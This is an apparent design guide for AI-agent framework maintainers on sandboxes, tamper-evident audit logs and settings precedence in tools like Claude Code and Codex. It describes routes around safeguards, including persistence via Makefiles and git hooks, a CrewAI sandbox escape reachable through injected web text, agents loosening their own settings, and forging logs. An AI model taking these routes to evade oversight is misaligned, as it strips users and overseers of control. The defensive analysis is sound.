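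A framework's maintainer can't know every credential on a developer's machine, but does know which ones the framework itself uses, such as the key for calling the model. The maintainer can permanently keep those out of the commands the framework runs, since there is hardly ever a good reason for a command to read them.

### Harm that a sandbox does not stop

Some harm happens after the sandboxed command has finished. An agent can write a harmful line into a project's Makefile, a file of build instructions, and the line runs with the user's full access the next time the user types `make` in an ordinary terminal. Zed's *Sandboxing* gives several such examples, including code that an editor's tools run automatically when they analyse a project. The sandbox allows these changes by design, because the agent's job is to write project files.

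Zed permanently closes one of these routes. Git, the usual program for tracking changes to code, can run scripts from a project's `.git` folder. No approval lets a command in Zed's sandbox write to that folder, even if the user has allowed writing everywhere else. Claude Code similarly protects its settings and Git's scripts, and the only way to lift the protection is to turn off all of the sandbox's file limits. These are short, fixed lists inside a sandbox that developers can otherwise adjust, much like the refusals on Hermes's hardline list. They have gaps too. Zed notes that an agent can create a second Git project inside the first and control its settings.

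A sandbox also can't prevent an agent from misusing a service it is permitted to use. Microsoft's agent was permitted to shut down virtual machines, and it shut one down at the wrong time. For now, Microsoft requires a person to approve every change the agent makes and blocks all deletions, while the company develops a separate model to estimate the risk of each action.

AWS is trying written rules that depend on what the agent has already done. Its Strands Box sends shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history of the agent's actions. It refuses any action they check unless a rule permits it. A developer can cap payments at $100 a day, for instance, or block outgoing requests once the agent has read a customer's file. Marc Brooker, who described the design for AWS, told Zorz that it requires more trusted code than other sandboxes,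 and that a bug in that code could let an action bypass the rules. The rules also don't cover files the developer lets the agent access directly.

### Defaults and opt-outs in five products

| Product | Default | Opt-out | If no sandbox is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On. Commands can write in the project and temporary folders, with no network | `danger-full-access` mode, or `--yolo`, which also removes approvals | Warns at start-up on Linux. OpenAI suggests an outer container |
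| Claude Code | Off | For users who turn it on, a retry outside the sandbox or a list of excluded commands | Runs commands without it, unless `failIfUnavailable` is set |
| Zed | On. Commands can write in the project, with no network | `allow_unsandboxed`, or approval for a single command | May run the command anyway, with a warning in its output |
| Claude Cowork | On. A virtual machine holds only the folders the user has chosen | Anthropic describes none for the code Claude runs | Claude can still talk to the user |
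| Strands Box | On. Checked actions need a rule that permits them | Direct file access skips the rules but not the operating system's limits | Runs only on Macs with Apple's own chips |

OpenClaw falls between these, with the mixed default that Wang and colleagues found. Most of these descriptions come from the products' makers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust these products, though he praises Anthropic's account.

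OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three sandbox modes for Codex: `read-only`, which lets the agent look at files but not change them without approval; `workspace-write`, the usual default; and `danger-full-access`, which removes the sandbox boundary. Approval is a separate setting, so a developer who is tired of prompts can turn them off with `--ask-for-approval never` and keep the sandbox. This is a good design because it gives impatient developers a less drastic option than full access. But `--yolo` is quicker to type and removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

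In Claude Code the two layers are harder to separate. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may run it again outside. The user has to approve the retry in ordinary mode, but in `bypassPermissions` mode it runs without a prompt. That mode also lets sandboxed commands connect to hosts not on the allowed list, unless someone has locked the list. A developer might turn on the sandbox to make bypass mode safe, and the agent could still leave it without asking. Even in ordinary mode, an allow rule for `curl`, a common download tool, also approves running it outside the sandbox. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false stops the retries. A maintainer who offers a similar retry should leave it off whenever nobody is there to approve it.

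### When the sandbox is missing

A sandbox that fails unnoticed is worse than one the developer has turned off, because the developer keeps relying on it. The code interpreter tool in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, ran the model's Python code in Docker containers. When Docker wasn't available, the tool switched without warning to a weaker sandbox inside Python itself.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, explains the result in its notice *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). The weaker sandbox blocked a list of Python modules, but the list had a gap. An attacker who could influence the agent, for instance through text on a web page, could use the gap to escape the sandbox and run code on the machine. The notice does not report any actual attacks.

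CrewAI replied that its documentation described the fallback and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available, but it acknowledged that people might expect the container to be enforced throughout. At first it planned to forbid the missing module, show clearer warnings and consider an option to fail closed. By 20 May 2026 it had removed the tool, including the Docker sandbox, and was telling developers to use external sandbox services.

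Removing the tool ended the silent fallback, but developers who want their agents to run code now have to connect a sandbox themselves. Some may instead write a short function that runs whatever code the model produces, with no isolation. CrewAI could have kept the Docker version and refused to run code without it, but it would then have had to maintain a sandbox that fails on many machines.

Other products are more open about a missing sandbox, to varying degrees. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code in May 2026 showed a warning before running commands without one, but the current documentation doesn't mention a warning. Zed puts its warning in the command's output, where a busy user may miss it. Cursor tells the user that the sandbox is unavailable and falls back to running only commands on an approved list, according to the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling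 back to allowlist mode for this session*. Users there reported the message on recent Macs where the sandbox still worked in Cursor's editor, so a sandbox can be unavailable even on a computer that supports it.

Losing the sandbox matters most when the framework has stopped asking for approval because it relies on the sandbox. Claude Code limits this danger by automatically approving only commands that run inside the sandbox. If the sandbox is missing, the ordinary permission checks return. In bypass mode, however, those checks approve almost everything, so without the sandbox nothing stops `rm -rf ~/old-project`.

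A product can fail closed and still be useful. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't do anything. Anthropic then moved the agent's control loop outside the machine and left code execution inside. Claude can now help the user find the fault, and the machine's limits still apply to the code Claude runs. Similarly, a coding agent whose sandbox fails could refuse to run commands but still read files and answer questions.

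### Computers and tasks that strain a fixed sandbox

Bubblewrap often can't start inside an ordinary container because it needs privileges the container doesn't grant. Claude Code has a setting that lets its sandbox start there, but Anthropic warns that the setting considerably weakens the protection. OpenAI suggests relying on the outer container and running Codex in `danger-full-access` mode. This advice is sound if the developer has set up the container properly. But careful developers then use the same switch as people who want no limits, and an auditor who finds it in a script can't tell which kind of developer wrote it.

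A compulsory sandbox can lead people to weaken security on the rest of the computer. Attackers have often abused a kernel feature that the sandboxing tool Bubblewrap depends on, so recent versions of Ubuntu, a popular Linux system, restrict it. OpenAI's instructions include a command that lifts the restriction for every program. Anthropic and Zed instead explain how to make an exception for Bubblewrap alone, which maintainers should prefer.

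Windows has no simple equivalent of Seatbelt for limiting one program's access to files. Claude Code and Zed can sandbox on Windows only through WSL, a system for running Linux programs there, although Codex also has a native Windows sandbox. Turning on `failIfUnavailable` in Claude Code makes it exit on ordinary Windows machines. *Request for official clarification on Windows sandbox support*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that an agent called AGY stops with the message that Windows doesn't support sandboxing, and asks for a fallback or workaround. A maintainer who makes the sandbox mandatory without supporting Windows can expect many such requests, and some users will switch to a less strict framework.

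Hardware and local services cause smaller but more frequent problems. Apache Magpie's *sandbox troubleshooting* describes sandboxed commands that can't reach a YubiKey, a small device that holds a login key, even though it works normally on the computer. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and most database programs can't connect because they ignore the proxy. The usual remedy is to run the affected tool outside the sandbox. That can be a large exception, because a command that controls Docker can often control the whole machine.

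Strong isolation can also hide the agent from a company's own security staff. When companies asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic explained that the virtual machine blocked that software too. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but they can't monitor the agent live.

These cases are reasons to avoid requiring one particular sandbox, but they are much weaker reasons to let an agent run unreviewed commands with no isolation. A developer whose container can't run Bubblewrap already has some isolation from the container itself, and a Windows user can work in WSL or a virtual machine after some set-up.

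### Requiring isolation without prescribing the sandbox

A framework could require a sandbox, either its own or one the developer provides. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a limited version of this rule in Claude Code, which will not start in bypass mode with administrator rights outside a recognised sandbox.

This rule applies only to administrators, so it protects fewer people than it seems to. Anthropic tells everyone to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, yet someone with an ordinary account on an unprotected laptop can start it after accepting a warning once. An ordinary account has permission to delete `old-project` and every other file its owner has. The rule also blocks some developers who have followed the advice on isolation. In *back out bypassPermissions*, a developer whose containers all ran with administrator rights records that Claude Code refused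 to start in this mode. The developer went back to an explicit list of allowed tools. That is a safer result than many people would expect from a refusal, but it is only one case.

A maintainer could apply the rule to every account and check for isolation by testing what a command can do. Looking for signs of a container isn't enough, because a developer may have given the container access to the whole home folder or to Docker's controls. Anthropic suggests that users check the sandbox by having Claude run a few commands that should fail, such as creating a file called `sandbox-probe` in the home folder. The framework could run such tests itself, as Fokou's paper describes for OpenParallax. It could try to write outside the project, read a hidden credential and connect to an address that isn't on the list. It should repeat the tests during long sessions, since Docker can stop after an agent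 has started.

Some safe arrangements would fail these tests. For example, a disposable virtual machine that contains only a copy of a project may reasonably let the agent write anywhere and connect to any site. The developer could declare this arrangement in a configuration file that the agent can't edit, with a setting such as `outer_isolation = "disposable-vm"`. A developer on an unprotected laptop could use the same setting, but unlike typing `--yolo`, that would put a false statement where an auditor can find it.

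The sandbox requirement should apply when the agent runs commands that nobody reviews. If no sandbox is available but a person is present, the framework could ask them to approve each command instead, as long as it makes the change obvious. Approval is a weak substitute, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so it should not run commands until a sandbox is available.

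In a developer kit, a maintainer can apply this rule to the built-in tools that run commands or the model's own code, but applying it to functions the developer writes is much harder. A function that issues refunds usually runs inside the developer's own program, and a sandbox that let it contact the payment service would also let it refund the wrong customer. The maintainer can require a permission decision before such a function is called, but only the payment service can reliably limit how much money the function's key can move.

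## Deciding on logs

A payment service can cap an agent's refunds, but the agent can still refund the wrong customer within that cap. Somebody then needs the audit log to find out why. The log doesn't block anything, but if a maintainer lets developers turn it off like other debugging output, nobody will know which of the other layers to repair.

### What a record of one tool call should contain

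Suppose a user comes back from lunch and finds that `old-project` has gone. An investigator needs six facts about the call that deleted it.

| Field | Example | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The user's account and session | Whose request it was, and whom to ask what they meant |
| Which agent | A sub-agent that the main agent started | Whether the main agent made the call or delegated it |
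| Arguments | `rm -rf ~/old-project` | What the call was aimed at |
| Rule applied | "Allow `rm`", from the user's saved list | Which setting let it through |
| Decision | Allowed without asking anyone | Whether a person had a chance to stop it |
| Result | Succeeded at 13:14 | Whether the harm happened, and when |

The log should include refused calls too, because several refusals followed by a success suggest that the agent found a way around a check. If a hook rewrites a command before it runs, the log should include both versions.

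Ordinary security software already records part of this. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that such software mostly shows what happened, such as a file changing, and leaves security staff to work out why. When the software flags odd behavior by Codex, an AI agent at OpenAI checks Codex's own logs for the original request, the approvals and the results, and people review its analysis. OpenAI records the text of its employees' prompts for this purpose, but advises customers to leave that setting off unless their policy permits it.

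An investigator may be unable to answer their main question even when a log has most of these fields. When an organisation turns on Claude Code's event export, the entry for the deletion shows by default the tool (`Bash`), the decision ("accept") and its source ("config"), but not the command. According to Anthropic, "config" can mean a project setting, a personal rule, company policy, a command-line flag, the permission mode or an earlier approval in the same session, and the event doesn't show which. So the investigator can't tell a forgotten rule from `bypassPermissions`. In SDK sessions, every call that matches a saved "always allow" choice appears as "user_permanent", so one click can look like twenty separate approvals. A maintainer can avoid both problems by recording the exact rule and the file it came from.

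The "who asked" field can also identify the wrong party. Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* warns that in a product serving many customers, the identity fields show the product's own credential unless the developer adds each customer's identity. In Slack channels, Claude works under an identity that the whole organisation shares.

### What five frameworks record by default

Most frameworks now support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending a program's records to a collector, a server that stores them for monitoring. The frameworks differ in what they record by default.

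| Framework | Starting state | Where records go | Arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | On | OpenAI | Included |
| Claude Code and its SDK | Export off | A collector the organisation chooses | Left out |
| Codex | Export off | A collector the user chooses | Part of each result included |
| Microsoft Agent Framework (Python) | On, with no destination | Wherever the developer sends them | Left out |
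| LangChain | Off until configured | LangSmith, the screen, a file or a local logger | Depends on the method |

The OpenAI Agents SDK gives an investigator the most information without any set-up. OpenAI's *Tracing* says that the SDK records model responses, tool calls, handoffs between agents and safety checks, then sends them to OpenAI every few seconds. A developer can turn tracing off with the variable `OPENAI_AGENTS_DISABLE_TRACING=1`, with one function call, or with a setting for a single run. Narrower controls can leave out the inputs and outputs or send the traces to the developer's own server. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* recommends reducing tracing rather than removing it. But a developer who objects only to sending data to OpenAI may use the first switch they find and lose the whole record.

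Claude Code and Codex both keep some history on the user's machine, but neither exports its events to a collector unless someone turns that on. Both also have separate telemetry for their makers. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, Codex sends OpenAI anonymous usage and health data by default. These data don't include the commands the agent ran, so they wouldn't help an investigator. Claude Code deletes its session transcripts after 30 days unless a setting changes the period. Anthropic also changes the transcripts' format between versions, which makes them a poor basis for an audit tool.

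The two products also handle logging settings in a stranger's project differently. Codex ignores them and prints a warning, according to OpenAI. Claude Code doesn't let a project turn on log export or redirect it, but a project can turn export off by setting the exporter variable to `none`, unless company policy, a settings file named at start-up or the environment that started Claude Code has already set that variable. A developer who turned on export only in their personal settings could therefore lose the log by opening somebody else's repository. Maintainers should ignore projects' logging settings, as Codex does.

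Logging can also conflict with the sandbox. OpenAI warns that if a user turns off network access for the Codex command-line program, its events can't reach the collector. The user then has to allow just the collector's address or go without the outside copy of the logs.

In May 2026, Microsoft accepted a source code change that turned on recording by default in the Python version of its kit (TaoChenOSU (2026), in *[BREAKING] Python*). Nothing keeps the records until the developer chooses where to send them. In the C# version, the developer has to add recording to each agent or model connection, according to Microsoft's *Observability*. Openlayer, a monitoring company, warns that without message content, traces from Microsoft's kit arrive "looking healthy" but contain nothing to evaluate.

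LangChain's main tracing service is LangSmith, which developers turn on by setting environment variables, including an account key. They can instead attach a free component that passes events to a local logger. Future AGI, another monitoring company, describes other components that print events to the screen or write them to a file. Developers can therefore keep a local record without paying, but they have to set it up themselves.

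### A hash chain with three entries

Anyone who can edit a log can make a forgotten rule look like a user's approval. A hash chain helps to reveal such edits. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one letter of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the framework calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's text together with the previous entry's fingerprint:

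fingerprint of entry 2 = H(fingerprint of entry 1 + text of entry 2)

The fingerprints below are invented and shortened to four characters. A common hash function, SHA-256, produces 64.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the home folder; allowed, read-only | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | `rm -rf ~/old-project`; allowed by bypass mode | 7c1e | b402 |
| 3 | Wrote `summary.txt`; allowed by bypass mode | b402 | 59da |

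Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to say "approved by the user". A checking program combines `7c1e` with the edited text and gets `e8f3`, but the entry still lists `b402`, so the check fails at entry 2. If the forger replaces `b402` with `e8f3`, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still gives `b402` as the previous fingerprint.

Anyone can run the hash function, so a more careful forger could also recalculate entry 3, which might then end in `1d77`. Every check would then pass. On a real log, a short program could recalculate thousands of later entries almost instantly. A chain therefore offers little protection if it sits entirely on a machine the forger controls.

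An investigator can detect the change by checking the log against a copy of the last fingerprint, `59da`, kept on a server that neither the agent nor the forger can write to. The copy also shows whether somebody has cut entries off the end. The chain alone can't show this, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The fingerprint only proves that the log has changed, so the investigator needs a full copy of the log on the other server to recover the original text.

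None of this reveals an action that the framework never logged. If the agent ran a script called `tidy.py` and the script deleted the folder, the log might contain only `python tidy.py`. The chain and every copy of it would still be valid. An investigator would have to compare the log with an independent record, such as the operating system's list of file changes or a storage service's own log of deletions.

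The framework can at least avoid losing records of the calls it handles. Claude Code exports its events in batches, every five seconds by default, and any events still waiting are lost if the program is killed. An agent that deletes a folder and then crashes might leave no exported record of the deletion. A safer design writes the decision to disk before the tool runs and adds the result afterwards. If a decision has no result, an investigator can tell that something interrupted the call.

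### The case against a permanent log

A complete log of an agent's work contains a lot of other people's information. An agent that answers customers' emails handles their names, complaints and sometimes medical details, and a log of the arguments and results of its tool calls stores a second copy of these details. Even a log that omits this content shows when each employee used the agent and how often they approved or refused its requests, which an employer could use to monitor staff.

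Logs can also end up containing passwords and keys. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace*, the documentation for an agent tool, gives the examples of an agent whose debugging output includes an API key from its input, and a trace that records a login token returned by a tool. If nobody can turn off such a log, the framework keeps collecting secrets that a thief could use.

Leaving content out of logs by default helps, but the switch that controls this can fail. An automated review found that an early version of the Microsoft contributors' change could have recorded prompts and tool arguments in production when a developer expected one of the kit's functions to keep them out.

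Some customers' contracts forbid a provider from keeping their data. OpenAI's built-in tracing is unavailable to organisations with its Zero Data Retention arrangement. A framework that required this kind of tracing would exclude those customers or give them a good reason to fork it. Turning tracing off may not be enough for them either. In *Sensitive data in logs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that their information still appeared in another part of OpenAI's dashboard after they disabled tracing. The framework sends every prompt to the model's provider, so a switch in the framework can't control what the provider keeps.

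Microsoft's contributors took developers' objections seriously enough to make the off switch hard to reverse. Once a developer calls `disable_instrumentation()`, other libraries in the program can turn recording back on only by explicitly overriding that choice, and Microsoft's contributors ask library authors not to do that on a user's behalf. This is almost the opposite of a fixed log, and it suggests that some developers had found software turning on recording unexpectedly.

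Storage cost is a weaker objection. OpenAI's *Tracing* page for its hosted agent service gives an example in which a main agent and two sub-agents made ten tool calls in 97 seconds. At that pace, they would make about 3,000 calls in an eight-hour day. If each log entry took 500 bytes without content, the day's log would take 1.5 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. If each entry also held 60 kilobytes of output, the default limit for one item in Claude Code's traces, the log would take 180 megabytes. A company with thousands of agents would notice the cost of storing logs that large.

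Nearly all these objections concern what the log contains or where the framework sends it, so few apply to a short local record that a shell command ran under a particular rule.

### What European law asks of logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires records with an opt-out, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what those records may contain.

Under Article 12(1) of the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. Article 12(2), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires that a system be able to record events relevant to identifying when it may present a risk or has been substantially modified, to monitoring it after it reaches the market, and to monitoring by the organisation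 that uses it.

The Act doesn't specify which data most systems must record, as the appliedAI Institute points out. Article 12(3) lists specific data, including the start and end of each use and the people who checked the results, but it applies only to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, presents that list as the minimum for every high-risk system. A framework maintainer who copied the list would record details most agents don't need and could still omit the rule that allowed an agent to delete something.

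Article 19 requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Claude Code's 30-day default for transcripts would be too short if those transcripts were the only logs of such a system.

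The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including software. If the maker's risk assessment shows that Annex I's logging requirement applies, the product must provide security-related information by recording and monitoring relevant internal activity, including access to or modification of data, services or functions. It must also give the user a way to opt out.

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the data minimisation rule, requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purposes for which an organisation processes them. Under Article 5(1)(e), an organisation may keep data that identify people only as long as those purposes require.

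The AI Act and the GDPR are easier to reconcile than they seem. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's retention rules where they conflict, and the purposes in Article 12(2) help determine which data are necessary. An investigator who wants to know why an agent deleted a folder needs the command and the rule that applied, but rarely a copy of every file the agent read. The duty to keep logs is therefore a weak justification for recording everything.

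*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs and tool calls does not satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Regulators don't have to accept that reading, but the point about oversight is useful. Claude Code's traces, for example, can record how long a call waited for a user's permission, and a user who approved a long command in half a second probably didn't read it.

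The opt-out in the Cyber Resilience Act is harder to reconcile with a fixed log. Read plainly, it applies to the recording itself, so a log that no user can turn off would be risky in any product to which the requirement applies. But the Act requires an opt-out only for the user, not for the agent, a downloaded project or any library in the program.

### A small fixed record with removable content

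A maintainer could therefore make a short local record of each decision impossible to remove, while letting developers remove the logged content and choose whether to send anything elsewhere. Apache's tool already has a switch of this kind. Setting `GOFANNON_DISABLE_USER_TRACE=1` leaves out of the trace what the agent's own code printed or logged, but the trace still shows which agents ran, in what order and for how long.

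The remaining record can still contain private data. Apache's tool keeps full error messages, which can include a password or a customer's name. It also keeps the labels under which the agent stored data, and a developer may have used email addresses as labels. To make the record safe enough to be permanent, a maintainer should allow only fixed fields, such as an error's type, and keep free text with the removable content.

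Removing the content makes the record less useful. In the case of the missing folder, the record might show that a shell command ran at 13:14 under bypass mode and succeeded. An investigator could learn from this that nobody approved the command and which setting to change, but not that the command deleted `old-project`. If the framework also stored a fingerprint of the command, an investigator who suspected `rm -rf ~/old-project` could calculate its fingerprint and compare the two.

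A plain fingerprint would be a mistake, though, because common commands are easy to guess. Anthropic makes companies opt in before Claude Code exports a fingerprint of their policy settings, since someone could recover a short policy by hashing guesses. Mixing a secret key into each fingerprint prevents this as long as the key stays out of the log. The framework can also calculate the hash chain from these fingerprints, so that deleting a customer's data later doesn't break the chain.

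The user's name has to be removable too, since it is personal data even when the command is not. The fixed record can hold a random session number instead, and a separate file can list which person each number belongs to. Once the organisation deletes that file on schedule, an investigator can still see which rule failed but can no longer ask the user about it.

A local log also has to be protected from deletion. If the agent's commands can write to the log file, the agent may delete it while cleaning up, so even a log that can't be turned off, like OpenParallax's, belongs outside the folders the agent can change. Many developers run agents in containers that they delete after each task, along with any log stored inside. The framework should let them keep the log on a disk that outlasts the container, and warn them at start-up if they haven't.

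If the framework carries on when a full disk prevents it from writing log entries, anyone who can fill the disk can turn off the log. But if it stops completely, a trivial fault halts all work. The framework could reasonably let the agent keep reading files but refuse calls that change anything, at least until somebody frees some space.

Sending records elsewhere should stay optional in the framework, but a company can require it on its own machines. As a lightweight compromise, a maintainer can offer to send only the latest chain fingerprint to an outside server. This makes later edits to the records detectable without revealing the prompts or commands, and customers with strict contracts may accept it more readily than a full trace.

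The user's opt-out should be a start-up setting that only the person or organisation running the agent can change. The agent, project files and plugins should not be able to change it. Turning logging off should create a final entry with the time and the account that did it. A developer who builds on the framework could still delete the logging code, but couldn't turn off logging for all their customers with one line of configuration.

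## Deciding who may switch a layer off

The agent, project files and plugins should not be able to switch off the log or any other layer. A maintainer who will fix only one thing should make sure neither the agent nor any file it can write can weaken the limits on the agent.

This rule takes almost nothing away from developers. A developer who wants `rm -rf ~/old-project` to run without a prompt can still turn the prompts off, or delete the folder by hand. They know what the folder holds, and a colleague can ask them about it afterwards. When an agent turns the prompts off, no person has made that decision. The agent may have misread a request or followed an instruction planted on a web page, which are the situations the prompts exist for. Mozilla removed Firefox's switch because unwanted software could flip it, but an agent framework can usually keep the switch and move it somewhere safer.

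People like having the agent edit its own settings. A developer who is tired of approving `npm test`, for example, may ask the agent to add a rule allowing it. The agent can still draft that rule, as long as a person applies it, and it can be free to add restrictions itself. Claude Code already treats permissions and restrictions differently in downloaded projects. According to Anthropic, a project's allow rules take effect only after the user has trusted the folder, but its deny and ask rules apply at once, "since they only restrict".

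The rule has to cover more than one settings file. Anthropic's list of protected paths includes the stored copy of an organisation's policy, its signature, and any settings file the user named at start-up. In auto mode, the reviewing model also blocks Claude from two actions that would loosen the limits without changing any settings: starting a second agent with its approvals off, and sending keystrokes to the terminal pane where Claude Code is running.

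No maintainer can list every such route, so the operating system should protect the switch where possible. On Linux and Macs, Codex reads an organisation's rules from a file in `/etc/codex`, a folder that an ordinary account normally can't change. This could help even a developer who works alone, because an agent running under their account would need the administrator password to loosen the rules.

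Claude Code breaks the rule in bypass mode, where the agent can write to its own settings. A developer who chooses this mode agrees to let the agent act without asking, which is a separate decision from letting it change the limits on later sessions. Claude Code's protected list treats the two decisions as one, because it covers both the agent's settings and ordinary project folders, such as `.vscode`, that an agent may have good reason to change. A maintainer could split the list so that the agent can write to the project folders in bypass mode but can't write to its own settings in any mode.

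### Which settings file wins

Most programs combine settings from several files, and the file most specific to the current project usually overrides the others. This works well for preferences such as tab width, where a project's choice should override a developer's habit, but badly for safety settings, because a stranger may have written the project's file.

Suppose a developer downloads a project whose settings file asks for no prompts. The developer's own file asks for prompts, and their employer forbids working without them. In Claude Code and Codex, the files might contain these lines:

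| Who wrote it | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The downloaded project | `defaultMode: "bypassPermissions"` | `approval_policy = "never"` and `sandbox_mode = "danger-full-access"` |
| The developer | `defaultMode: "default"` | `approval_policy = "on-request"` and `sandbox_mode = "workspace-write"` |
| The organisation | `disableBypassPermissionsMode: "disable"` | `allowed_approval_policies = ["untrusted", "on-request"]` and `allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]` |
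| Result | Prompts stay on | Prompts and sandbox stay on |

Claude Code takes the starting mode from a command-line flag if there is one, then from the settings files, then from its built-in default. Among the files, the organisation's managed settings override the project's, and the project's override the developer's. `bypassPermissions` is an exception. When a project's file sets it, Claude Code ignores the setting and starts the session in Manual mode, which prompts for permission.

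The organisation's setting is needed to stop the developer, not the project, from skipping permission checks. Without it, the developer could type `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, because a command-line flag outranks an ordinary settings file. Anthropic says that nothing on the command line can override a managed permission rule.

The exception covers only two modes, `bypassPermissions` and `auto`. If the project sets `acceptEdits`, that value overrides the developer's choice of `default`. Claude Code then edits files and runs common file commands, including `rm`, in the project folder without asking. A developer who chose to see every prompt could stop seeing many of them after opening somebody else's project.

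Hooks have a similar problem. A developer may turn off all hooks in their own settings file so that a stranger's project can't run its own programs, but the project's settings can turn them back on. Anthropic therefore tells developers to turn hooks off on the command line for runs without a person present.

According to OpenAI, Codex ignores a project's configuration file, hooks and rules unless the developer trusts the project. If the developer does trust it, the project's values can override the developer's own, and only the organisation's requirements keep the prompts and sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex replaces a forbidden value with a compatible one and notifies the user. OpenAI doesn't promise that the replacement will be the developer's own setting, so a developer who had chosen a stricter policy should check which policy Codex applied.

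If an employer has set no requirements, trusting a project in Codex could therefore mean starting with no prompts and no sandbox. Claude Code handles this case better, because people often trust a project in order to build it and may not realise they are also accepting its settings for how closely to supervise the agent.

A simpler rule would avoid these exceptions by applying the strictest value of any setting that limits the agent, whichever file it comes from. Both products already do this for some of their rules. In Claude Code, a deny rule from any settings file overrides an allow rule from any other. In Codex, an organisation's command rules can only forbid a command or require a prompt, and they merge with the user's rules so that the most restrictive decision applies. The developer who added this wrote in the change history that a "you must always allow this command" rule made no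 sense to them.

The strictest value is sometimes wrong for a particular job, and a project that forbids everything would be a nuisance. But the developer would notice the restriction at once and could ask for an exception, whereas nobody notices a missing prompt.

### What an administrator lock leaves open

An administrator who locks one setting may leave open another that does nearly the same thing. Even when bypass mode is forbidden in Claude Code, a developer can add `Bash` to their allow rules, and most shell commands will run without a prompt. To prevent this, the administrator has to set `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, which makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from every source except managed settings. A company that only forbids bypass mode, the better-known restriction, may believe that its developers approve each command when many of them don't.

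New modes can also fall outside existing restrictions. Claude Code has separate settings to forbid bypass mode and auto mode. If a company had forbidden only bypass mode, its developers' sessions would have started in auto mode once Anthropic made that the default. Auto mode may well be the safer choice, but Anthropic would have made that choice for the company.

Codex avoids this by having administrators list what they permit. In its newer system of permission profiles, which was still in beta in July 2026, any profile the administrator leaves off the list is forbidden. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, this includes built-in profiles that OpenAI adds in future versions. Maintainers should copy this approach, although developers will then have to wait for an administrator to permit a new mode, even a good one.

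Lists can still leave gaps when several apply to one person. In Codex, an administrator can write different rules for different groups of employees. If someone belongs to two groups, Codex applies only the rules of the first group that matches and doesn't fill in missing fields from the second. If the first group's rules limit only the sandbox and the second's limit only approvals, an employee in both groups gets the sandbox limit but not the second group's limit on approvals. An administrator reading both sets of rules could easily assume that both applied.

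A locked setting also has to be stored where the developer can't edit it. OpenAI distinguishes requirements, which users can't override, from managed defaults, which only set the starting values. On Windows, the managed defaults file is in the user's own `.codex` folder, where a developer can edit it, while the requirements file is in a system folder. An administrator who wants to enforce a rule therefore has to put it in the requirements file.

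### When the organisation's policy does not arrive

Companies with Business or Enterprise accounts can keep their Codex requirements on OpenAI's servers, and Codex downloads them when a developer signs in. This saves the company from installing a file on every machine, but Codex then needs a rule for what to do if the download fails.

As of June 2026, OpenAI described Codex's process for loading managed requirements as "best-effort". Codex looks for a valid stored copy of the requirements. If it has none, it tries several times to download them. If that fails too, Codex "continues without the managed requirements layer". A developer whose company forbids `--yolo` could therefore use it whenever the policy service was unreachable and the stored copy had expired, unless the company had also set the rule on the machine itself.

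However, *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of Codex's change history, shows that the feature arrived on 30 January with a note to switch later "from fail-open to fail-closed". The developers made that switch on 27 February, at first only for the command-line program. In the code that followed, Codex won't load its configuration if it can't load the requirements for a Business or Enterprise account. It tries to load them up to five times and gives up after 15 seconds.

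The documentation is therefore probably out of date on this point, although the desktop app or the editor extension may have behaved differently for a time. A company that depends on the lock should test this by starting its own version of Codex on a test machine that has no stored copy and can't reach the policy service, then trying a forbidden mode.

Failing closed is the better choice here, because if the lock fails open, anyone who can block one internet address on their own machine can remove it. The usual objection is that a fault in one service then stops everybody's work. But a developer signed in to Codex through ChatGPT needs OpenAI's servers to reach the model anyway, so many of the faults that block the policy would stop the agent regardless. The stored copy covers short interruptions.

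A program can also restrict what it does instead of refusing to start. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* describes a command-line tool that switches to a restricted mode when the policy file contains an error, and shows a banner explaining why. If the file is missing, the tool applies the user's own settings, as if there were no policy. Deleting the file therefore gives the user more freedom than damaging it. Snowflake's choice is understandable, because most people who have no policy file never had one. A framework can distinguish a deleted file from one that never existed if the user's account records whether their organisation has a policy.

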